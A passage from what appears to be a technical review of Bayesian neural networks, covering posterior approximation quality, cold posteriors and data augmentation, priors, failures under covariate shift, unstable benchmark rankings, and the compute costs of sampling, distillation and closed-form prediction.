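|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian reference, one chain against the other two | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 89.63 | 92.67 | 0.099 |
| SGHMC | 89.38 | 91.98 | 0.109 |
| Langevin | 89.32 | 91.54 | 0.110 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 87.46 | 90.96 | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 |
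| Variational, independent Gaussians | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 |
| One network, SGD | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 |

The mini-batch samplers came closest, and only the single network was further away than the variational method. Izmailov and colleagues write that the deep ensemble came closer than plain Langevin sampling, but their figures show Langevin slightly closer. The ensemble is clearly closer than the variational method, which supports the view that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average at least as well as some methods that are called Bayesian.

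The reference had the best accuracy and NLL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. It also matched or beat the other methods on nearly all the measures for five small regression datasets, so the Bayesian account does well on these scores.

A closer approximation to the posterior did not consistently give better calibration. The single network had the worst ECE throughout, and the other methods were all comparable. On CIFAR-10, every method except the single network was underconfident, including the reference. The deep ensemble and the variational method were the best calibrated, even though every sampler in the table was closer to the reference. Both made more confident predictions than the reference did, so their approximation errors probably offset some of the underconfidence that a more faithful sampler would have reproduced. The variational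 method was also particularly well calibrated on CIFAR-100.

The comparison also leaves out data augmentation and sets aside a fifth of the training images. Under these conditions, a single network reached only 83% accuracy. A standard ResNet-20 trained with augmentation on all the images reaches about 92%, which is higher than the reference. The results show what accurate inference adds under matched conditions, but those conditions put ordinary training at a disadvantage.

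### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reached a much less favourable conclusion. They sampled not only the posterior but also sharper and flatter versions of it,

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [p(D | θ) p(θ)]^(1/T),

where T = 1 gives the Bayesian posterior. Unlike the temperature in temperature scaling, this T changes which weights the sampler visits. If the posterior is Gaussian, its variance is multiplied by T, so at T = 0.01 the draws spread a tenth as far from the mean. At T = 0, only the most probable weights remain. With T = 0.1, the sampler behaves as if the training set contained ten copies of every example, and it sharpens the prior by the same factor.

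For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a temperature of T = 1 gave worse accuracy and NLL than a single network trained with SGD. Both scores improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and they stayed better than the single network's down to T = 0.0001. ECE and the Brier score also improved. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this the cold posterior effect. If it is a general property of neural networks, the true posterior is the wrong target, and there is little point in approximating it more closely.

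They also found that other researchers had been sharpening posteriors for years, often without discussing it. Four earlier papers on mini-batch samplers used temperatures from 0.2 down to less than 0.001, in two of them originally by accident. In variational inference, giving the KL term a weight below 1 has the same effect, and published weights ranged from 1/2 down to 0.00001. Other examples are the Flipout experiments that cut this weight by a factor of ten, and the use of IVON with the training-set size set to a billion instead of 17,000, which amounts to a temperature of about 0.00002. Good results from "Bayesian" networks may therefore come from distributions much narrower than the posterior.

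Wenzel and colleagues then tested possible causes one at a time. Poor sampling was an obvious candidate, because they had used mini-batches and no accept-or-reject correction. To check it, they generated artificial data from a small network with weights drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best on average, and compared their sampler with full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The two samplers agreed closely, and both did best at T = 1. On the real data, changing the mini-batch size or the variance of the prior did not remove the effect. Wider and deeper networks needed lower temperatures. Wenzel and colleagues concluded that sampling was accurate enough and suspected the prior, but did not find a complete explanation.

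### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues ran the code that Wenzel and colleagues had released and switched off data augmentation. The cold posterior effect disappeared:

| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, T = 1 (%) | Accuracy, T = 0.1 (%) | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, augmentation | 87.46 | 91.12 | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response normalisation, augmentation | 85.47 | 89.63 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
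| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.93 | 85.20 | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response normalisation, no augmentation | 84.27 | 80.84 | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Under both kinds of normalisation, cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it. On IMDB, where no augmentation was used, the Hamiltonian sampler had its best accuracy and NLL at T = 1. Its ECE was slightly better at lower temperatures, so even there the Bayesian posterior was not the best calibrated.

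Someone who wants good predictions from this sampler should still augment the images and use a cold posterior. The best row in the table combines augmentation with T = 0.1, and giving up augmentation to work at T = 1 would lower accuracy from 91% to 87%.

Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, worked out why augmentation has this effect. Suppose each image xᵢ has K possible altered versions tⱼ(xᵢ), and every training step picks one at random. Averaged over these choices, the sampler's gradient is the gradient of a different posterior:

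p(θ) Πᵢ Πⱼ p(yᵢ | tⱼ(xᵢ), θ)^(1/K)

Each of an image's K altered versions counts as 1/K of an observation. If the network always gave the K versions the same prediction, the image would still count as one full observation. If its predictions for them were unrelated, the original image would count as only 1/K of an observation, which is the same as raising the temperature to K. Real augmentations fall in between. The same derivation holds for variational inference.

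The best temperature should therefore fall as augmentation becomes more varied, and Kapoor and colleagues confirmed this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With flips alone, which give two versions of each image, T = 1 had the best NLL. With random crops, which give roughly a hundred versions with or without flips, the best temperature was between 0.01 and 0.1. With AugMix, which chains many kinds of distortion, it was 0.0001 or less. This graded response is stronger evidence than the effect's disappearance when augmentation is off.

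### Label noise, and a model that needs no cooling

Augmentation worsens an existing problem, which is that a wrong likelihood gives a wrong posterior even with perfect inference. In regression, for example, the modeller chooses a noise variance. If the true variance is 1 but the modeller assumes 4, then a quantity estimated from n measurements with a flat prior has a posterior variance of 4/n, which is four times too large. A temperature of 1/4 corrects this exactly.

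The usual classification model has no such setting. Kapoor and colleagues show what it implicitly assumes in a simplified case, where the prior treats every possible set of class probabilities for a training image as equally plausible. After one observed label, the expected probability of that label is 2/(C + 1) with C classes. For CIFAR-100, this comes to 2%. A temperature T on the likelihood counts the label 1/T times and raises the expected probability to

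(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T),

which is 50.5% for T = 0.01. A real network ties the predictions for different images together, so its actual confidence will differ from these figures, and nobody knows by how much. But human annotators chose and checked the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and hardly any of the labels are wrong. A model that leaves much room for label noise will be underconfident on such data, which may be why the Hamiltonian reference was underconfident even without augmentation.

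One can put the belief about label noise into the model instead of lowering the temperature. The noisy Dirichlet model of Kapoor and colleagues adds a prior that favours confident predictions on the training images, whatever the class. A parameter α sets the prior's strength, and with C classes the expected probability of the observed label becomes (1 + α)/(1 + Cα). For 100 classes and α = 0.01, this is again 50.5%. On augmented CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary model had its best accuracy at T = 0.001, while the noisy Dirichlet model with α = 0.000001 did about equally well at every temperature, including T = 1. When Kapoor and colleagues deliberately corrupted some labels, the best values of T and α changed with the amount of corruption.

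Wenzel and colleagues regard cold posteriors as a sharp departure from Bayesian principles, partly because a likelihood raised to a power no longer sums to 1 over the classes. At T = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04. Kapoor and colleagues reply that one can assign the missing 0.32 to an extra class that never occurs in the training data, or treat the power as a count of repeated labels. The second reading makes the mathematics consistent, but each image still has only one label, so the extra counts come from a belief that labels are reliable, not from the data.

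Augmentation is not the only possible cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with data curation, augmentation or the prior alone. Kapoor and colleagues also discuss work by Nabarro and colleagues, who built a valid likelihood for augmented images by averaging the network's outputs over the altered versions, and still found that cooling helped. That result is hard to explain if augmentation causes the effect only by breaking the likelihood. Kapoor and colleagues reply that a valid likelihood can still describe the data badly. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves more generally that the effect occurs only if the Bayesian posterior underfits.

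Data augmentation probably explains most of the published cases in which cold posteriors predict better, and underfitting explains the rest. Either way, these cases are evidence against the usual combination of likelihood, prior and training practice, which more accurate sampling cannot fix. An approximation that is too narrow may predict better for the same reason a cold posterior does. The temperature, or the weight of the KL term, is therefore another setting to choose on held-out data.

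### How much the prior matters

The prior is the other part of the model that could be wrong. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for a ResNet-20 from the standard normal prior and ran the CIFAR-10 images through the network. A typical draw assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes. Averaged over 100 draws, the classes were almost equally likely. The prior therefore doesn't favor any particular class, but it puts high probability on networks whose predictions barely depend on the image, which is a strange assumption for an image classifier.

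Yet on familiar inputs, changing the prior makes little difference. Izmailov and colleagues varied the variance of a Gaussian prior over a wide range, and the Hamiltonian sampler beat an ordinary network at every value. On IMDB, a Gaussian prior gave an ECE of 0.029 and an NLL of 0.311. A logistic prior, which allows more large weights, gave 0.024 and 0.304, and a mixture of two Gaussians gave 0.025 and 0.317. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior makes nearly every draw very confident, but that the draws disagree enough to keep their average well calibrated. For some test images, the probability of the true class varied from almost 0 to almost 1 between draws.

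Priors can matter more when data are scarce. In *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) designed a prior for networks that infer the unknown parameters of a scientific simulator. Each training example for these networks may take a long time to compute. Bayesian networks with this prior were less overconfident than similar methods that didn't use Bayesian networks, and they worked with few training examples.

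A prior also strongly influences the posterior wherever the training data provide no information, since the posterior stays close to the prior there. This influence is barely noticeable on ordinary test images, because they vary in the same ways as the training images.

### Bayesian averaging on corrupted images

Research on calibration under distribution shift largely starts from a 2019 benchmark in which Ovadia and colleagues compared a handful of methods on increasingly shifted data. Deep ensembles performed best and variational inference worst. One natural interpretation is that independent Gaussians approximate the posterior poorly and that a closer approximation would stay better calibrated under shift.

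Izmailov and colleagues could test this with their reference. They used CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths, and averaged over all of them:

| ResNet-20, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with reference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian reference | 70.91 | 86.00 |
| One network, SGD | 71.04 | 72.01 |
| SGHMC, cyclical and preconditioned | 73.42 | 79.65 |
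| Variational, independent Gaussians | 75.40 | 75.47 |
| SGHMC, cyclical step size | 76.43 | 80.93 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 76.99 | 79.29 |
| SGHMC | 78.20 | 78.98 |
| Langevin | 78.80 | 77.99 |

On corrupted images, the method that approximated the posterior most closely had the lowest accuracy, although it had beaten the single network by six percentage points on clean images. Among the four mini-batch samplers, the two that agreed most with the reference were also the least accurate. Many papers present good results on corrupted images as a benefit of Bayesian inference, but such results may be a sign of a poor approximation to the posterior.

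The reference usually had a poor NLL on corrupted images, but its ECE was better than that of other methods for some corruptions and worse for others. It was slightly better than the deep ensemble at recognising images from other datasets. The probability that a CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a house number was 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. Accurate inference made the network less sure about unfamiliar inputs, but it also worsened predictions that an ordinary network gets right.

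### Why unused weights cause the failure

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the damage to weights that the training data leave undetermined. The simplest example is MNIST, where the corner pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value 0, so the weights attached to it are always multiplied by 0 and do not affect the training loss. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior.

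This is harmless during training. But suppose that noise at test time raises 100 of these pixels to 0.5, and that the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3. The input to each hidden unit then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × 0.3 × √100 = 1.5, and the change is different for every unit and every draw. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, because they add to the penalty without improving the fit, so the trained network ignores the corners.

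The problem with constant pixels also arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness. The training data then determine only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. If noise makes one pixel brighter by 0.5 and the other darker by 0.5, the input to the next layer changes by half that difference. Izmailov and colleagues proved that weights keep their prior spread along such directions in fully connected layers, and proved the same for convolutional layers, where the directions are those of the small image patches that each filter processes. In their measurements, the weights along directions in which MNIST images barely vary had almost exactly the spread of the prior.

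Averaging over draws does not restore the lost accuracy, because the individual draws become too inaccurate. The reference study found that, on MNIST digits with strong added noise, a network trained with SGD was right almost 60% of the time, while a single Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draw was right only about 20% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.001 removed this difference, because the weights that the training data do not determine then stay near zero.

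The mechanism also explains why cruder methods hold up better. Deep ensembles, SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout all rely on ordinary training, where weight decay shrinks the weights that the data leave undetermined. For a variational fit with independent Gaussians, the two equal pixels match the earlier example of two weights whose sum is known and whose difference is not. The fit makes the difference far too certain, which understates the uncertainty but keeps the network stable when the pixels stop matching. It should not help with pixels that are always black, because a weight with no effect on the loss keeps its prior width under variational inference, as it does under the exact posterior.

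The size of the failure varied a great deal. For the ResNet-20 at the highest level of pixelation, accuracy was 44% with the Hamiltonian average and 69% with a single network. Small Bayesian convolutional networks trained on MNIST were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinarily trained ones when tested on house numbers. With fog or added brightness, one of the Bayesian networks did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble's accuracy stayed above 90%. The Bayesian networks were competitive when digits were rotated, scaled or shifted, which mostly preserves the relations between pixels.

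One remedy is a prior that keeps weights small in directions that the training data do not cover. Izmailov and colleagues give the first-layer weights a Gaussian prior with covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. The prior variance is 2α + ε in a direction where the inputs have variance 2, but only ε in a direction where they never vary. The prior uses the training images but not their labels. It made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles in most tests, although they still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. Lowering the temperature with the ordinary prior improved results on some kinds of noise, worsened them on other corruptions, and changed little on average.

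These experiments used small networks, because even those took hours on eight processors. The theory also covers only the first layer in detail, though weights attached to hidden units that are always off should behave the same way. Within those limits, the explanation is convincing, since it predicts which corruptions do harm and leads to a prior that reduces it. It also implies that every method that now avoids the problem would have it if it sampled the posterior exactly under a standard prior.

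### Realistic shifts

Artificial noise on small photographs is a narrow test. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shift between training and test data comes from the application itself. The tasks include estimating poverty from satellite images and identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. Five of the six involve fine-tuning a network already trained on a similar task. The methods included deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, last-layer Laplace, Bayes by Backprop, an early version of IVON, and the method that puts distributions only on row and column factors.

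They also reported a signed version of ECE, which leaves out the absolute values:

signed ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · (accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)

A negative signed ECE means overconfidence. It is −0.075 for the 200 predictions with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 in the first ECE example. The bins cancel out of the sum, so the signed ECE is just overall accuracy minus average confidence. It avoids the binning problems of ordinary ECE but can be zero for a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Seligmann and colleagues found that its absolute value was usually close to the ordinary ECE, because most models erred in the same direction on nearly all their predictions.

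Combining several independently trained copies of a Bayesian method generally improved both accuracy and calibration substantially. The main exception was fine-tuning large language models, where ensembles helped little and SWAG had the best calibration.

Seligmann and colleagues also compared the methods with the Hamiltonian draws that Izmailov and colleagues published for CIFAR-10. Modern methods that fit a single region came closer to those draws than deep ensembles did, and ensembles of the single-region methods came closer still. Izmailov and colleagues had found that deep ensembles came closer than variational inference, but they tested only a basic variational method, so the two results need not conflict.

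Here, closeness to the posterior and good calibration went together, at least for ensembles of Bayesian methods. This is encouraging for the Bayesian account, but it does not establish that closeness caused the better calibration. An ensemble of five SWAG models also has more varied members than one SWAG model, and that alone could improve its predictions. In addition, the reference used to measure closeness covers CIFAR-10, while the calibration results come from WILDS. The reference is also a doubtful standard on shifted data.

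Other causes can easily be mistaken for effects of the inference method. For example, on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, Seligmann and colleagues found that batch normalisation, rather than the change in the images, caused much of the drop in performance at new hospitals. They left the dataset out of their main comparison.

### Rankings that reverse

All these comparisons rely on the assumption that a ranking from one experiment helps predict the ranking in the next. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for small training sets in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*. They took one synthetic and four real regression datasets, drew 50 random training sets of each size from 30 to 500 examples, and trained six methods from scratch on every training set. They kept the test set fixed.

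Their main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which suits predictions of a quantity. It takes the predicted probability that the quantity lies below each possible value, compares it with 0 for values below the true one and 1 for values above it, and adds up the squared differences. Lower scores are better. Like NLL, it is strictly proper, but a few very bad predictions affect it less, and it varied much less between training sets. The table gives the average over the 50 training sets on the synthetic data, with the standard deviation in brackets.

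| Training examples | One network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.310 (0.037) | 0.240 (0.042) | 0.223 (0.029) |
| 50 | 0.277 (0.023) | 0.192 (0.015) | 0.206 (0.017) |
| 100 | 0.261 (0.019) | 0.178 (0.011) | 0.194 (0.014) |
| 200 | 0.247 (0.015) | 0.161 (0.006) | 0.186 (0.009) |
| 500 | 0.216 (0.008) | 0.149 (0.004) | 0.170 (0.005) |

The deep ensemble scored better with 30 examples, but dropout scored better with 50 or more. Zhan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores to estimate the probability that dropout is better on average. This probability was 0.014 with 30 examples and rounded to 1.000 with 50. On a dataset about the energy efficiency of buildings, it was close to 1 with 50 examples but had fallen to 0.019 by 200. On a dataset about the strength of concrete, it was 0.450 with 200 examples, and it remained unclear which method was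 better even with 500.

Even when we are sure which method is better on average, a single experiment may not show it. With 50 examples on the synthetic data, the gap between dropout and the ensemble is 0.014. If the two scores vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.023, so the ensemble would come out ahead in roughly one experiment in four. Zhan and colleagues call a gap detectable if a new experiment would show it with the right sign at least 80% of the time, which here would require a gap of about 0.019. With 500 examples, a gap of 0.005 would be enough, and the actual gap is 0.021.

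Measured coverage, the share of true values that fell inside a method's 90% interval, was even less stable. With 50 training examples, Zhan and colleagues found that it had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points for dropout and 16.9 for SWAG, even after they excluded the SWAG runs that had failed to converge. A single experiment of that size is hardly enough to distinguish a calibrated method from a badly overconfident one.

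The study covers only regression with small networks and at most 500 training examples, so it does not show that rankings on CIFAR-10 or WILDS are mostly noise. With tens of thousands of examples, the choice of training set should matter much less. But the reversals on the energy data and the synthetic data are real changes in which method is better, and more repetitions would only confirm them.

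Larger networks show similar changes. When Wenzel and colleagues reduced the training set for their ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the NLL of the Bayesian posterior at T = 1 rose gently while that of an ordinary network rose sharply. On the film reviews, the Bayesian posterior deteriorated faster than the ordinary network. Part of the reason may be that a small training set leaves more combinations of inputs constant by chance, and so more weights undetermined. Izmailov and colleagues also found that Bayesian networks can do worse than ordinary training when data are very scarce.

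Published error bars rarely include variation from the choice of training data. The Hamiltonian study trained every method on the same 40,960 images, so its standard deviations over three runs reflect only the randomness of training. Large gaps, such as that between the single network and the other methods, should remain with a different sample. The difference in distance between the deep ensemble (0.115) and Langevin sampling (0.110) is too small to show which is more Bayesian. Someone choosing a method for a few hundred medical records should repeat the comparison on several random subsets of those records, because a benchmark with 50,000 photographs provides little guidance about them.

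## What each approach gives for the same computation

In most of the comparisons so far, the methods used different amounts of computation. They compared an average over 64 weight draws with a single forward pass, and chains that ran for extra steps with networks that had already stopped training. A fairer test gives every method the same amount of computation, but the methods divide it differently between training and prediction.

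### The costs side by side

The table counts the training of one ordinary network as 1. The numbers of members, chains and draws are typical of published experiments.

| Approach | Training | Weight copies stored | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network with temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-pass methods (SNGP, DUQ, evidential networks) | 1 to 7 | about 1 | 1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | about 1 | 1 |
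| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 32 |
| SWAG | almost 2 | about 21 | 30 |
| IVON, averaging draws | 1 to 1.2 | 2 | 64 |
| IVON, closed-form prediction | 1 to 1.2 | 2 | 1, taking 2 to 3 times as long |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 4 | just over 1 | 4 |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sampling, 10 chains of 100 draws | 12 to 122 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The training figures come from different networks and machines, so they are only roughly comparable. The number of forward passes is also an imperfect measure of prediction time, because BatchEnsemble can process its passes together and some single-pass methods need a lot of computation after the pass.

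IVON and Monte Carlo dropout train about as fast as an ordinary network but need dozens of passes per prediction. A deep ensemble takes more computation to train but much less per prediction, so which approach needs less overall depends on how many predictions the network will make.

### When prediction outweighs training

Shen and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 on about 1.2 million ImageNet images for 200 epochs, which took around 30 hours on eight processors with either IVON or the ordinary optimisers. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so training on an image once takes about as much as three forward passes. The whole run therefore takes about as much as 1.2 million × 200 × 3 = 720 million forward passes.

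A network that predicts with one pass has used as much computation on prediction as on training after 720 million predictions. A network that averages 64 draws reaches that point after about 11 million predictions, or a little over four days of video from one camera recording 30 frames a second. With 1,000 draws, it takes 720,000 predictions, or less than seven hours of video.

Five independent networks take 3.6 billion passes to train and five per prediction, while IVON takes 720 million to train and 64 per prediction. IVON therefore uses less computation in total up to about 49 million predictions. It takes much less for a research group that evaluates a model on a few test sets, but not for a company that runs the model on every uploaded photograph.

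### Equal computation on small problems

Supporters of sampling published two comparisons in 2026 that account for computing time. In one, Sommer and Rügamer used the airfoil dataset, 1,503 measurements of the noise made by wing sections, and a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. On ten processor cores, one Markov chain of 1,000 draws predicted about as well as a deep ensemble of 35 networks, and the ensemble took longer to train. Variational inference and the Laplace approximation did worse than the chain.

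In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) matched computation more closely. On airfoil, training and sampling one member took 12.2 times as long as training an ordinary one, so they compared 10 sampled members with 125 ordinary ones. The sampled members had an NLL of −0.77, against −0.03 for the ordinary ones, and about half the typical error. (NLL can be negative for a continuous quantity.) On ionosphere, a set of 351 radar signals to sort into two classes, a sampled member took 8.3 times as long as an ordinary one. A single sampled member reached an NLL of 0.154, while 8,000 ordinary networks reached 0.292 with nearly 1,000 times as much computation.

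The ionosphere accuracies, 94.4% and 91.5%, differ by only about two signals, because the test set holds about 70. Results on datasets of this size also depend on how the data are divided into training and test sets. In a separate airfoil experiment by Kobialka and colleagues, the NLL of the sampled networks had a standard deviation of 0.29 over three such divisions, almost as large as their average lead over a ten-member ensemble. The gap of 0.74 in the matched comparison is much larger than that, so it is good evidence that adding ordinary networks could not replace sampling on this problem.

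The ratios of 12.2 and 8.3 seem to contradict Sommer and Rügamer's claim that sampling takes about as long as optimisation. Much of the difference probably arises because MILE, the sampler in these tests, runs 60,000 steps however small the problem is, while a tiny network finishes ordinary training long before that. Kobialka and colleagues used a mini-batch sampler on a ResNet with 76,106 weights, and sampling added only about 25% to the training time. The claim is therefore reasonable for some mid-sized networks but is not a general rule. The extra time does not weaken the airfoil result, because the ensemble received an equal amount.

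Network size is a more serious limitation. The networks for airfoil and ionosphere had roughly a thousand weights each, while a ResNet-50 has about 26 million. The advantage was already small on the 76,106-weight ResNet, where ten chains classified 82.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with an NLL of 0.515, compared with 82.2% and 0.534 for ten ordinary networks. Twelve or thirteen ordinary networks would have taken as long to train as the ten chains and might have closed part of that gap.

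These budgets also cover only training. The ten sampled members on airfoil produce 10,000 sets of weights, so each prediction takes 80 times as many passes as it does with the 125-member ensemble. This hardly matters for a network of a thousand weights, since all 10,000 copies fit in about 40 megabytes, but 10,000 copies of a ResNet-50 would take up a terabyte.

### How quickly more draws stop helping

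The gain from averaging shrinks in a predictable way. If S draws are independent, the expected NLL of their average exceeds the NLL of an average over infinitely many draws by approximately

v / (2Sp²),

where p is the average probability of the true answer and v is the variance of that probability between draws. Take the three predictions from the worked average, 0.98, 0.70 and 0.30, and suppose that a draw is equally likely to give any of them. The excess is 0.11 nats with one draw, 0.05 with two, 0.011 with eight and 0.001 with 64. Eight draws achieve about nine tenths of the possible gain, and the other 56 passes are worth a hundredth of a nat. Successive draws from a Markov chain resemble each other, so they add even less.

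Adding draws or chains gave diminishing returns in two studies. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues found that extra draws at prediction time improved accuracy and NLL, but the improvement levelled off. Kobialka and colleagues ran up to 10,000 chains on one problem, and most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20, although the score kept rising slowly.

Averaging predictions over a few draws of the weights from a fitted Gaussian can be worse than predicting once with the mean weights. Each draw displaces the weights randomly, which usually makes the network predict worse, and averaging over a few draws may not make up that loss. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, measured this with a ResNet-50 trained by IVON on ImageNet. The mean weights gave 77.2% accuracy, two draws 76.4% and four draws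 76.9%.

ECE, by contrast, fell at first and then rose as the number of draws increased. It was 0.035 with the mean weights, 0.012 with two draws and 0.016 with four, and Shen and colleagues reported 0.022 with 64 draws for the same kind of network. The first few draws probably corrected the overconfidence, and the rest made the network slightly underconfident. The last 60 draws improve NLL here but not ECE.

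Yet published sampling experiments often use hundreds or thousands of draws. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction with a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as long as with an ordinary one, even when ten processor cores share the passes. They don't count the time needed to load weights that do not all fit in memory.

### Keeping only some of the draws

The simplest saving is to keep fewer draws, and the difficulty is to know how many are enough. Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, treat this as a statistical test. For each new draw θₖ, they divide the probability it gives to all the labels in a validation set by the probability that a reference network θ₁ gives to them. They multiply these ratios as the chain runs:

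Eₖ = [L(θ₂)/L(θ₁)] × [L(θ₃)/L(θ₁)] × … × [L(θₖ)/L(θ₁)]

Sampling stops when the product reaches 100. If the draws were independent and on average no better than the reference, the chance of ever reaching 100 would be at most 1%. The rule discards any chain that never reaches 100.

The product changes quickly. With 1,000 validation images, a draw whose NLL is 0.001 nats per image lower than the reference's multiplies the product by 2.7, so five such draws take it past the threshold of 100. A single draw that is 0.005 nats per image better also does so. Reaching the threshold therefore shows that the draws beat the reference, but not that the average has stopped improving.

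Sommer and colleagues tested the rule on a vision transformer with 22 million weights, using Imagenette and 16 chains:

| Vision transformer on Imagenette | Sets of weights | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 16 | 0.905 |
| Stopped early, trained network as reference | 16 | 0.755 |
| Stopped early, first draw as reference | 158 | 0.795 |
| All draws | 1,600 | 0.759 |

One draw from each chain did as well as a hundred from each. It also beat the deep ensemble by 0.15 nats with the same amount of computation at prediction time, which is the strongest evidence for sampling on a network of this size. But much of the improvement was already present in the chains' first draws. A single early draw had an NLL of 1.39, compared with 1.61 for a single trained network. The trained networks may have been overconfident, in which case temperature scaling would have given the ensemble part of the same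 gain.

The other tests had mixed results. On CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet, the rule kept between a tenth and a sixtieth of the draws, and their average did not fully match that of the complete chains. When Sommer and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals, about four draws per chain, instead of 1,000, were enough to beat the deep ensemble. On an income classification task, the draws never passed the test against the trained networks, so the rule kept the plain ensemble and avoided all the extra passes.

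Stopping early saves far more computation at prediction than during sampling. With MILE's default settings, 50,000 of the 60,000 steps are warm-up, so a chain that stops at its fourth draw still runs more than five sixths of the steps. Sommer and Rügamer recommend storing nearly all the draws on disk and choosing among them afterwards, because discarding draws at regular intervals loses information. Disk space is cheap, and estimating the probability of a rare outcome takes more draws than estimating an average.

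### Distillation, and stopping early on easy inputs

Distillation replaces the draws with a single new network, the student, which learns to reproduce their averaged prediction. If the average gives class k a probability of p̄ₖ and the student gives it qₖ, training minimises

−Σₖ p̄ₖ log qₖ,

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. For the ImageNet example, computing the 64-draw average once for each training image takes 77 million passes, and training a student for another 200 epochs takes 720 million. The student then saves 63 passes per prediction, so distillation pays for itself after about 13 million predictions.

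However, the student can learn that the average is 0.66 without its output showing whether the draws all gave 0.66 or gave 0.98, 0.70 and 0.30. To preserve the epistemic part of the uncertainty, the student must also predict how much the draws disagree. It may not reproduce their disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, because it learns only from its training images, on which good draws mostly agree. Sommer and Rügamer expect distillation to become a key technique, and they use the term to include compressing many draws into a few informative ones. They present it as a research programme and do not measure how much accuracy or calibration it preserves. They also ask for public collections of draws on which to compare methods.

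A system can also run more passes only on difficult inputs. Heidelberg University's *Building AI That Knows When Not to Trust Itself* lists this among the practical uses of uncertainty estimates but gives no figures. Suppose a system runs four draws on every input, stops if they agree, and otherwise continues to 64. If 80% of inputs stop early, the average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16 passes, a quarter of the passes needed to run all 64 draws on every input. However, four draws can agree by chance. If a fifth of all draws favour a different answer, four random ones will all miss it 41% of the time. Stopping early is therefore safest when the system only needs the most likely answer, and riskier when it must recognise unfamiliar inputs.

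### Prediction in closed form

When the distribution over the weights is a Gaussian, one can avoid drawing weights altogether. Li, Klasson and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, pass a mean and a variance through the network in place of each single number. If the inputs to a layer have means mᵢ and variances vᵢ, and the weights have means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, then a unit's output before the nonlinearity has

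mean = Σᵢ mᵢμᵢ and variance = Σᵢ [mᵢ²σᵢ² + vᵢ(μᵢ² + σᵢ²)],

assuming that everything is independent. In the first layer, where the inputs are known exactly, this is the formula behind the local reparameterisation trick, which goes on to draw a random output. Here the calculation simply keeps the variance. For the nonlinearity, Li and colleagues replace the curve with its tangent at the mean. The output mean is then the value of the curve at that point, and the variance is multiplied by the square of the slope.

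The unit in the earlier example had a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.17. Suppose a ReLU follows, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones as they are. The tangent at 0.30 has a slope of 1, so the approximation leaves the mean and variance unchanged. The correct values are 0.36 and 0.11, because the ReLU cuts off the negative part of the distribution. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer.

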